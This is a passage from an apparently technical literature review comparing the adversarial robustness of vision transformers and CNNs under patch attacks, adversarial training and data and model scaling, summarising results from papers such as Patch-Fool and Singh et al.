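*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) targets the same weakness. It picks the grid cell that receives the most attention in an early layer, then changes its pixels to increase both the classification loss and the attention paid to that cell. For CNNs, which have no attention weights, it picks the cell with the largest gradients and increases only the classification loss.

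Fu and colleagues report that DeiT-S was 16.31 points less robust than ResNet-50 when the attack changed one cell. Under 20 steps of PGD on the whole image at a budget of 0.001, the same DeiT-S was 18.70 points more robust, with 53.70% accuracy to ResNet-50's 35.00%. Its clean accuracy was also 3.38 points higher. The models were official checkpoints with different training recipes, so this comparison alone can't show that architecture caused the reversal, but it is consistent with Gu and colleagues' matched comparison.

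The attention-specific parts of the attack contribute less than its design suggests. Attacking a randomly chosen cell with an ordinary classification loss reduced DeiT-S to 7.41% accuracy, and choosing the cell by attention reduced it to 6.25%. On the larger DeiT-B, adding the attention term to the loss lowered accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%. A ViT's weakness to patches is therefore easy to expose without an attention-specific attack. The weakness is also less consistent across model sizes than the headline gap implies. With the ordinary loss, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 were almost equally accurate when one cell was attacked (22.12% and 22.64%), but with two cells DeiT-B fell to 1.32% and ResNet-152 to 7.41%.

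Two variants of Patch-Fool test which property of the perturbation reverses the ranking. Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels may change, and Mild Patch-Fool limits how far each may change. The accuracies below show the effect of each limit:

| Perturbation | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One whole cell, any strength | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| About 25 pixels in one cell, any strength | 68.99% | 57.01% |
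| About 200 pixels in one cell, any strength | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere in the image, any strength | 3.57% | 0.16% |
| One whole cell, at most 8/255 per value | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| One whole cell, at most 32/255 per value | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| One whole cell, at most 128/255 per value | 14.50% | 24.64% |

DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 when the attack changed few pixels in the cell or changed them slightly, and less robust when it changed most of them by a large amount. Concentration matters even when the number of changed pixels stays the same. Changing about 250 pixels hurt DeiT-S more than ResNet-50 when they all lay in one cell, but hurt ResNet-50 more when the attack could place them anywhere. With the pixels spread over 16 cells, the two models were almost level, at 1.44% and 1.24%. This pattern fits attention capture, which requires a large change to one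 token.

The point where the ranking changes probably depends on how the models were trained and where the patch is placed. Gu and colleagues also limited a single-cell attack to 8/255, and it fooled DeiT-small slightly more often than ResNet50 (4.1% and 2.9%). Fu and colleagues found the opposite ranking at that strength. The ResNet50 that Gu and colleagues tested had been trained with the transformer's augmentation. Fu and colleagues attacked the official ResNet-50 at its most sensitive cell, and its accuracy fell by about 25 points.

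*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) reached similar conclusions about patch size, using public models and 300 test images. Transformers did worse than ResNets when the attack's patches matched the token size, but about as well or better when the patches were smaller. The largest gap depends heavily on one network, ResNet-101. With one 16×16 patch, it kept 49.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 17.3% for DeiT. With 300 images, the difference between ResNet-50 and DeiT could be chance.

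They also found transformers less robust when the attack could change five patches by only one grey level, contrary to the pattern in Mild Patch-Fool. This result is hard to interpret. The attack left DeiT with 6.31% accuracy, while Fu and colleagues' attack on four patches left DeiT-S with 28.33% despite a limit eight times as large. Joshi and colleagues give their limit as one grey level when reporting the results but as eight when describing the setup, so the perturbations may have been larger than one grey level.

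### Texture patches and CutMix

Bai and colleagues found the opposite ranking under a different patch attack. They compared matched DeiT-S and ResNet-50 models with nearly equal clean accuracy. Under attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. The black-box Texture Patch Attack covers parts of the image with textures from a fixed dictionary. By default, it placed four patches covering up to 10% of the image, about 20 times the area of one grid cell.

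Bai and colleagues suspected the training recipe, since only DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation. CutMix seemed especially relevant because its pasted rectangles resemble the attack's patches. They retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations:

| Model | Augmentation | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 24.3% |
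| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | All three | 47.7% |

CutMix alone was enough to put ResNet-50 ahead. The last two rows compare the architectures most closely, since both models were trained with the same three augmentations, and their scores differ by less than a point. With ten patches instead of four, the ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and RandAugment kept 34.5% and DeiT-S kept 28.9%.

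The original 28-point lead was therefore due to augmentation. Augmentation can't explain why Gu and colleagues found ResNets more robust, because both of their models were trained with the DeiT recipe. It doesn't seem to explain much of Fu and colleagues' gap either. Their official ResNet-50 was trained with lighter augmentation than DeiT-S, but converting their results for randomly chosen cells into fooling rates gives about 91% for DeiT-S and 59% for ResNet-50. That 32-point gap is close to the 31 points Gu and colleagues found with matched training.

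The disagreement more likely comes from what the attacker can put in the patch. Four texture patches covering up to 10% of the image lowered DeiT-S's accuracy from 76.8% to 47.7%, so it kept about 62% of its clean accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' test, two small cells with freely chosen pixels fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% of the images it had classified correctly. A texture from a dictionary can hide part of an object or suggest another one, but the attacker can't adjust individual pixels to change a particular attention key. The texture attack is therefore a poor test of attention capture.

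### Alignment and placement

Alignment with the token grid affects how well a patch works on a transformer. Gu and colleagues made patches for one grid cell, where they fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images, and then moved them without optimising them again. After a shift of one pixel, the patches fooled the model on less than 0.3% of images. After a shift of 16 pixels, which puts the patch exactly over the next cell, they fooled it on about 8%. The corresponding rate for ResNet50 was only about 0.3%.

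An attacker can also optimise a patch for an unaligned position from the start. Gu and colleagues' fooling rate against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% with aligned patches to 47.9% with patches at random positions. DeiT-small was still more vulnerable than ResNet50, so alignment accounts for only part of the gap.

A patch's position in the image matters more for CNNs than for vision transformers. Gu and colleagues' patches fooled DeiT-tiny about equally often in every cell, but they fooled ResNet18 much more often near the centre. This held even for pictures whose main object was in a corner, perhaps because central pixels influence more of a CNN's units. Their main results are averaged over many positions, so they understate how vulnerable a ResNet is to an attacker who chooses the best position.

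*Give Me Your Attention* always put its patch in the top left corner, which favours a CNN even more. With the patch there, ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for DeiT-B and 0.1% for ViT-B. The paper acknowledges that a patch in the centre could affect a CNN more.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, let the attacker search for the best patch position. Their attack tries all 196 grid cells, plus 169 unaligned positions centred on the points where four cells meet. It runs 20 steps of Auto-PGD at every position, keeps the most promising fifth of each type, and runs another 480 steps at each of those. This takes about 42,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 250 for Patch-Fool.

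The search almost eliminated the difference between the two architectures. On 1,000 images, accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. In DeiT-S, aligned patches raised the loss much more than unaligned ones, as expected from attention capture, but either type fooled the model on every image. The most robust model, with 4.1% accuracy, was XCiT-S, a transformer with added convolutions that computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens.

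Fooling a plain transformer with one patch takes a weaker attack than fooling a ResNet. Gu and colleagues' attack needed an average of 294 steps to succeed against DeiT-small and 455 against ResNet50. But neither model has useful robustness to a single patch covering 0.5% of the image once the attacker has enough computation and can choose the patch's position.

Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 13.1% to 0% with the patch in the top left corner. They used Auto-PGD on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, without an attention-specific loss. The earlier attack's failures on DeiT-B therefore came from its optimiser or its loss. Fu and colleagues had found DeiT-B more robust to one patch than its smaller versions, but Croce and Hein's result gives little reason to expect size to protect a model from a well-optimised attack.

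Adversarial training on small whole-image perturbations also made models more robust to patches, even though they saw no patches in training. Under Croce and Hein's search, an adversarially trained DeiT-S kept 21.4% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In Fu and colleagues' tests on smaller adversarially trained models, ResNet-18 was slightly ahead of DeiT-Ti against one patch and clearly ahead against two, with 11.58% accuracy compared with 6.25%. The ranking of adversarially trained models therefore also depends on which models and which attack are tested.

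### Patches designed to look realistic

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, studied patches meant to be printed and carried past a camera, with border control and surveillance as the intended applications. A patch optimised for one image in one exact position is of limited use in that setting. They fine-tuned four public ViT-B/16 models to decide whether a picture contained a person, using 25,000 image crops from a standard object-detection dataset.

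The experiment used a method adapted from one for hiding people from CNN-based detectors. The method optimises one patch to work across many images while randomly rotating, resizing and distorting it and changing its brightness. It also adds creases like those in clothing and favours patches that resemble a natural picture. Because the optimisation targets the ViT's own "person" probability, the experiment mainly shows that the method works on transformers as well as CNNs. It is much weaker evidence that a finished patch made for a CNN would fool a ViT.

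The attack success rate in the table is the share of person images that the model labelled "non-person" with the patch present:

| Model's pretraining | Attack success rate | Patch optimisation steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 40.04% | 3,024 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.40% | 4,015 |
| DINO, without labels | 99.97% | 3,039 |
| DINOv3, without labels | 65.17% | 5,328 |

Cools and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more varied data made the ImageNet-21K model more resilient. Two models are little evidence for this, and the patch for the ImageNet-21K model was also optimised for about 1,000 fewer steps than the patch for the ImageNet model. The 65.17% attack success rate against DINOv3 counts every person the model missed. Nearly half of those misses could be ordinary errors rather than effects of the patch, because one of the paper's tables reports that the fine-tuned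 model recognised only 68.58% of people in clean images. Another table, however, gives its clean accuracy as 94.2%.

The patches were also very large, covering 30% to 60% of the image in the tests, or roughly 60 to 120 times the area of a single grid cell. They could land anywhere, including over the person. Cools and colleagues did not test patches of random noise, so some attacks may have succeeded only because the patch hid much of the person. They also did not test a CNN for comparison. All the tests were digital, and the researchers leave printed patches, with real changes in lighting and viewing angle, to future work.

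## Architectures compared after adversarial training

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, and both reached about 35.5% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, where both had scored zero after standard training. This tie between two particular networks doesn't show how well either architecture can do. ResNet-50 is a 2015 design, and by 2022 CNN designers had replaced most of its parts.

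### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

In 2022, Croce and Hein turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T step by step and adversarially trained the network at each stage. Each run started from a network with standard training and lasted 16 epochs, with one attack step per image at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 images, at the same ℓ∞ budget and at an ℓ2 budget of 2, which they had not used in training.

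| Network | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With depth-wise convolutions | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| With a patch stem | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With a patch stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With all three | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The stem is the part of the network that first processes the pixels. ResNet-50's stem slides 7×7 filters over the image in overlapping steps, while a patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, as a ViT does. A depth-wise convolution applies each filter to a single channel instead of all channels. This requires fewer parameters, and Croce and Hein used the savings to make the network 1.5 times as wide.

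The whole conversion added 9.8 points of ℓ∞ robustness, of which the patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions together accounted for 6.9. They work mainly in combination. GELU alone added 1.5 points, far less than the nine that Bai and colleagues measured with a different recipe, but it added 6.0 to a network that already had a patch stem. Some of the later steps towards ConvNeXt lowered robustness. Layer Scale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors, raised ℓ∞ robustness by 1.4 points but lowered ℓ2 robustness by 7.2. With only 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two could be chance.

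The gain persisted with longer training. After 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7%, the version with all three changes reached 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S scored 35.6% in the same test, more than ten points below ConvNeXt-T, but it was trained with an older recipe, so the gap doesn't show that CNNs are better.

### Three architectures under one recipe

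Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, applied the newer training to both kinds of model. They compared three networks with 22 to 29 million parameters. ConvNeXt-T starts with small patches and reduces the resolution in stages. ViT-S keeps 196 tokens throughout and mixes them by attention. An isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses the same 16×16 patches as ViT-S and also keeps its resolution constant, but it mixes the patches with depth-wise convolutions. Comparing it with ViT-S therefore comes close to isolating the effect of replacing attention with convolution.

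They trained every network at 4/255 with two steps of Auto-PGD and tested it with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. They also trained a version of each with a convolutional stem, which replaces the patch stem with a few small convolutional layers. The table shows robust accuracy as they improved the recipe, with each row keeping the changes above it:

| Training recipe | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, conv. stem | Isotropic, patch stem | Isotropic, conv. stem | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem |
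|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 34.4% | 31.7% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Start from a model with standard training | 39.1% | 44.3% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs | 44.0% | 48.1% | 44.2% | 45.9% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

Clean pretraining, or starting adversarial training from a model that has already had standard training, added 7.3 points to ViT-S. It required no new images because the standard training also used ImageNet-1k. Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely from random initialisation, and a network that already recognises the classes gets through the early epochs more easily. Clean pretraining also allowed heavy augmentation from the first epoch, whereas Bai and colleagues had needed to phase it in. Singh and colleagues' own attempt to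 train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random initialisation failed.

Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's score by 4.9 points but ViT-S's by only 0.1. ViT-S then gained 4.8 points from longer training. Singh and colleagues say that isotropic networks such as ViT-S need more epochs to benefit from augmentation. However, they report no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the extra epochs might have helped even without heavy augmentation.

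With patch stems, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S in all four rows, by 5.3, 2.5, 7.3 and 4.6 points. With convolutional stems, the leader depends on the row, with ViT-S ahead by 2.1 points in the second and ConvNeXt-T ahead by 1.4 in the last. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, so the gap in the last row is small even before allowing for differences between training runs. Fine-tuning at 8/255 also left the two models 1.4 points apart, at 28.2% for ViT-S and 29.6% for ConvNeXt-T.

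Attention itself made little difference. With patch stems, ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt were always within 0.7 points of each other. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was ahead by 0.9 to 2.5 points. By comparison, changing the recipe raised the patch-stem ViT-S by 12.2 points.

Pretraining on more images didn't help. Singh and colleagues replaced some of the starting models with versions pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs of adversarial training, −0.3 after 300 epochs, and −0.4 for the larger ViT-B after 50. All the adversarial training still used ImageNet-1k, so these results don't show whether a larger dataset would help in adversarial training itself.

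### What the convolutional stem changes

An ordinary ViT-S turns each 16×16 patch into a token with one linear map. The convolutional stem replaces this map with four layers of 3×3 filters that move two pixels at a time, so each layer halves the image's width, taking it from 224 to 14. This still produces 196 tokens, but each now depends on a 31×31 region that overlaps its neighbours' regions. A normalisation step and GELU follow each layer, which makes the stem nonlinear. The stem adds 3.3% to the parameters and 8.1% to the computation. ConvNeXt-T starts from 4×4 patches, so it needs only two such layers, and its parameter count rises by 0.1%.

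At 300 epochs, the stem added 4.1 points of ℓ∞ robustness to ViT-S and 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T. It helped much more against attacks that the training did not cover. Under ℓ2 attack, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50.4% for ViT-S and from 38.0% to 48.4% for ConvNeXt-T.

This seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's ablation, where a patch stem more than doubled ResNet-50's ℓ2 robustness. They conjectured that non-overlapping patches help by reducing the input's dimension, which makes ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks more alike. If so, a stem with overlapping regions should do worse than a patch stem, but it does better.

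The size of the first filter may partly reconcile the two results. It is 7×7 in ResNet-50, 4×4 in ConvNeXt's patch stem and 3×3 in the convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues tried two-layer stems on ConvNeXt-T with first filters of 7×7, 5×5 and 3×3, and ℓ2 robustness rose from 38.8% to 44.2% to 47.8%. But the 4×4 patch stem scored only 38.1%, so filter size can't be the whole explanation. The difference between 5×5 and 3×3 also became negligible when the networks, including their stems, had standard training first. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps.

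### Larger models and the leaderboard

Larger models with convolutional stems were about as close. After 250 epochs of adversarial training, ViT-B reached 54.7% and ConvNeXt-B 56.1%, both with just under 90 million parameters. The gap was wider at medium size (48.8% for ViT-M and 52.4% for ConvNeXt-S). However, ViT-M had a fifth fewer parameters, and both models trained for only 50 epochs, which probably put the ViT at a disadvantage.

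All the tested models also became more robust when Singh and colleagues enlarged the test images slightly, even though this gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. At 256×256 pixels, ConvNeXt-B reached 57.3% and ViT-B 55.8%. The higher resolution presumably makes images easier to classify, and at 4/255 this outweighs the attacker's gain. At 8/255, enlarging the images helped ConvNeXt-B less, and at 288 pixels and above it reduced the model's robustness.

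Singh and colleagues also list a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B from another research group, each trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. The Swin-B scored 56.2% and the ConvNeXt-B 55.8%. Both families have remained prominent on RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 ImageNet models ranked highest there in February 2025 as candidates for its tests. They included the base and large versions of both ConvNeXt and Swin, and three further models built on the large checkpoints. A model's rank reflects its size and training recipe as well as its architecture, so the small gap between the matched Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B is better evidence about architecture than a gap between leaderboard entries.

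Swin's success is surprising because Shao and colleagues found that, with standard training, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S were far less robust than a plain ViT at a perturbation budget of 0.001. After adversarial training, the Swin and ConvNeXt families match or beat plain ViTs at a budget about 16 times as large. Robustness to tiny perturbations after standard training is therefore a poor predictor of which architecture will be most robust after adversarial training.

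### Attacks that training did not cover

The strongest remaining case for transformers concerns attacks of a different kind from those used in training. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change four values from 0 to 1, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 allows 75 such changes. Training at 4/255 never includes such a large change to any value.

Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S and ResNet-50 tied under ℓ∞ attack, but DeiT-S was much more accurate under the other attacks Croce and Hein tested. It kept 40.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 21.7% under ℓ1, while ResNet-50 kept 15.6% and 3.1%. DeiT-S was also ahead when the attacker could change any 100 pixels (24.5% to 5.7%) or a border two pixels wide (25.8% to 19.7%).

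Much of this gap is specific to ResNet. Singh and colleagues' models, again trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, scored as follows:

| Model | Stem | ℓ2 robust accuracy | ℓ1 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Patch | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 49.2% | 27.9% |
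| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 49.1% | 23.3% |

With patch stems, the three small models perform almost equally well. With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by about two points on both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but the isotropic ConvNeXt, which has no attention, is close to ViT-S on ℓ2 and ahead of it on ℓ1. ViT-B has the clearest advantage, leading ConvNeXt-B by about seven points on ℓ2 and nine on ℓ1. Singh and colleagues trained no isotropic ConvNeXt of that size, so the lead could come from attention or from constant resolution.

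These scores also vary with the training recipe. An earlier ConvNeXt-T from Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, with a patch stem and one-step adversarial training, kept 45.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. It scored seven points higher than Singh and colleagues' patch-stem version on that test, but about four points lower under ℓ∞ attack. Better training against one kind of attack can evidently reduce robustness to another.

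### The weight-sparsity explanation

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, argue that transformers in general are more robust to attacks not used in training. They adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then attacked them under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. The worst-case score, as in RobustART, counts only images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

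| Architecture | Type | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | Convolution and attention | 39.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Transformer | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| PoolFormer | Pooling instead of attention | 38.9% | 27.4% |
| VGG | CNN | 41.7% | 25.3% |
| Swin | Transformer with local attention | 41.3% | 25.0% |
| ResNet | CNN | 45.4% | 14.3% |
| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 33.7% | 8.8% |

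In this table, the ResNet does best on the attack used in training but badly on the others, which Liu and colleagues describe as overfitting to that attack. The results don't divide neatly between transformers and CNNs, since VGG, an old CNN, scores slightly higher than Swin, and CvT finishes last of the 20 models.

Their explanation starts from the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an ℓ∞ attack can shift a score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and a higher value allows a larger gap between training and test performance. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most Θ, the attack raises this complexity by at most

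εΘ · d^(1 − 1/p) / √n

where d is the number of inputs and n the number of training images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so the factor involving d is about 55 when p is 2 and exactly 1 when p is 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, thus removes the dependence on image size, and this kind of limit also tends to push many weights to zero. Liu and colleagues extend the bound to a simplified transformer block and propose that attention layers help because their weights are sparse. In CoAtNet, the weights that produce queries, keys and values were indeed the sparsest and the convolutional weights the densest.

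The bound doesn't quite fit the result it is meant to explain. It limits the gap between performance on training and test images under one kind of attack, but the transformers' advantage appears when the kind of attack changes. Liu and colleagues also measure sparsity as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one. A single very large weight would raise that share without reducing the sum of the absolute weights.

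Their own experiments support the explanation only modestly. Penalising large weights in the ResNet, to make it sparser, raised its worst-case accuracy by about two points, while some transformers were 10 to 20 points ahead. A CoAtNet with three attention stages had a worst-case accuracy of 30.3%. Replacing all three stages with convolutions lowered this to 27.6%, still 13 points above the ResNet, so most of CoAtNet's lead doesn't depend on attention.

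Patch size had a much larger effect. Shrinking PVTv2's patches from 4×4 pixels to single pixels raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.2% to 46.6% but lowered its worst-case accuracy from 33.5% to 21.1%. The network still used attention, but its results moved most of the way towards the ResNet's. This agrees with the stem experiments on ImageNet, where the first step of processing also had a large effect on robustness to other attacks.

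On ImageNet, the gap between Liu and colleagues' ViT and ResNet shrank from 15 points to under five (24.8% against 20.1%). Their sparsity scores also converged, to 0.95 and 0.92, which fits the sparsity explanation. Singh and colleagues' isotropic ConvNeXt fits it less well, because it has no attention but withstood ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks about as well as ViT-S. These results suggest that attention isn't necessary for robustness, but they leave open whether sparse weights help, because Singh and colleagues didn't measure sparsity. ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B is better evidence for transformers than the CIFAR-10 ranking, because it comes from full-sized images and a comparison with a modern CNN.

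### Theory for a simplified transformer

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove when adversarial training can succeed on a small model of a ViT. Benign overfitting means a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Earlier work proved this can happen under adversarial training for linear models and two-layer networks.

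In their model, each image consists of M patches. One patch contains one of two signal vectors, which determines the class, and the others contain random noise unrelated to the signal. The transformer has one attention layer and a fixed linear output layer. The attacker can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. If the signal has length ‖μ‖ and the noise has standard deviation σ, their bound on the error rate under attack simplifies to

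exp( −C · (‖μ‖ − τ)² / σ² )

where C is a constant. The attack acts as if it shortened the signal by τ. Suppose the bound on clean error is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. An attacker whose τ is half the signal's length raises the bound to e⁻², or 13.5%.

The attention layer's behaviour depends on the perturbation size τ. With small perturbations, the layer learns to favour the signal patch, much as in standard training. With moderate ones, the perturbations cancel what it would have learned, so every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M and the transformer acts as a linear model. The transformer can still reach the same error bound, but training takes M times as long and requires a stronger signal or more images. Once τ is at least ‖μ‖, the attacker can erase the signal, and no classifier of any architecture can have an error rate below 25%.

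The proof assumes that training finds the exact worst perturbation at every step, and that each patch has far more dimensions than the square of the number of training images. The synthetic experiments used only 2 to 22 training images, with τ at 5% of the signal's length. Zhang and colleagues found the predicted trade-off between sample size and signal strength in these experiments. They also found it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images.

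They also argue that their transformer needs less training time than earlier theory required for CNNs. But both figures are theoretical bounds derived under different assumptions, so they don't show which architecture trains faster in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that transformers are more robust, and in the moderate range its guarantee holds even though attention has learned almost nothing.

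## Scaling trends measured without an adaptive attacker

Larger networks and larger datasets might also bring robustness without adversarial training. The broadest evidence for this comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 public image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Models with more parameters or more training data made fewer errors on altered images. The paper presents this trend as a scaling law for adversarial robustness.

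### The scaling fits

The images came from six sources:

- Random perturbations change a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount.
- One set of geometric masks lays a pattern of circles over the picture at four opacities.
- A second set lays nested polygons over it, in seven variants.
- The object test cuts out the main object and pastes it onto a black or patterned background.
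- ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions, 19 kinds in this version, at five severities.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

For each model, Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the attack success rate within each of the six categories and then averaged the six results. DINOv2-G, a transformer with 1.1 billion parameters trained without labels on 142 million selected images, did best at 10.3%. ResNet-50 came out at 47.5%. Fitting a line to all 36 models gave

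ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

where ASR is the average attack success rate in per cent. Ten times more data goes with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times more parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. The first formula predicts 36.3% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 22.8% for one trained on 22 billion, so about 18,000 times more data lowers the prediction by 13.5 points.

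Individual models fall far from these lines. By a calculation from the paper's tables, dataset size accounts for about 14% of the variation between models and parameter count for about 29%. The six models listed with 1.2 million training images have rates from 22.0% to 65.8%, a spread more than three times the entire predicted effect of dataset size. PaliGemma, which handles both images and text, has the most parameters and the most training data of the 36 models, but its rate is 32.0%, not the 14.4% that the size formula predicts.

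The data trend also depends heavily on one unusual model, ViT-MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues tested it by training a single linear layer on top of its frozen features. It reached only 52.3% clean accuracy and had the highest attack success rate of any model. Without it, the fitted trend shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 points per tenfold increase in data and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

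Larger models also tend to have more training data (the correlation in this sample is 0.59), so each formula credits one kind of scale with some of the other's effect. A joint fit separates them:

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

With size held fixed, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images now lowers the prediction by only 2 points. Thirty-six models are too few to separate the effects of size and data precisely, and the paper gives no error bars, but the evidence is clearly stronger for size, because the size trend also appears within a single family. The four DINOv2 models share one dataset, and their average falls from 33% to 22%, 13% and 10% as they grow from 23 million parameters to 1.1 billion.

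### Quantity and curation of data

Zimmerli and colleagues argue that careful data selection matters more than quantity. Their main example is DINOv2-G, which beat two large SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images (18.9% and 15.6%). However, SigLIP models learn to match images with captions, while DINOv2 learns from images alone, so the models differ in training method as well as data.

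CLIP models, which also learn from captioned pictures, allow a closer comparison. Five of them used the same architecture, ViT-L/14, with different datasets:

| Dataset | Training images | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original set | 400 million | 26.5% |
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 23.1% |
| DFN | 2 billion | 24.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |

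The five averages lie within four points of each other, so neither the quantity nor the curation of the training data made much difference once the architecture was fixed. Curation did change which images fooled the models. The model trained on DFN, a heavily filtered dataset, handled changes of hue better than the one trained on the full MetaCLIP set (10.8% against 14.5%), but did worse under the most opaque circle mask (87.7% against 77.3%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

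The benefit of more data is clearest on ImageNet-R. All 17 models trained on at least 400 million images have attack success rates between 4.0% and 26.7% there, while the other 19 range from 17.9% to 76.3%. Large web collections probably contain many paintings and sketches, as the paper points out, so ImageNet-R's renditions may differ little from these models' training data. That benefit gives little reason to expect resistance to perturbations that an optimiser computes for one particular network, because web collections don't contain them.

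### A comparison with six people

The masks are meant to fool a model while leaving the object recognisable. To test whether people could still recognise the objects, Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people 25 pictures at each of four mask opacities, using the polygon mask that fooled many of the models most often. The participants chose among ten easily distinguished classes and were right 93.3% of the time at the highest opacity, which was about 50%.

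On the same task, ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, an ordinary ViT-B/16 59.5%, a CLIP model of the same size 69.1%, and DINOv2-B 86.5%. A second ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, scored 87.2%, about level with DINOv2-B, after just three epochs of fine-tuning with a similar but fainter mask applied to half of its training images. The protection was narrow, since the fine-tuned networks did worse when the masks had colours they hadn't seen in training.

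The gap between the people and the best two models is about six or seven points. The human score comes from roughly 150 answers, ten of them wrong. Those answers are enough to show that most pictures are still readable under the mask, but too few to measure the gap precisely. The comparison didn't include DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the main test.

### Average and worst case

Zimmerli and colleagues call these tests black-box attacks because choosing a mask or a corruption requires no access to the model. In this report's terms, they are tests of distribution shift, since the researchers fixed the changes in advance and applied the same ones to every model.

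Suppose there are K possible changes T₁ to T_K. The average attack success rate is

(1/K) · Σₖ P(the model is wrong on Tₖ(x))

while an attacker who can pick the change for each image succeeds with probability

P(the model is wrong on Tₖ(x) for at least one k)

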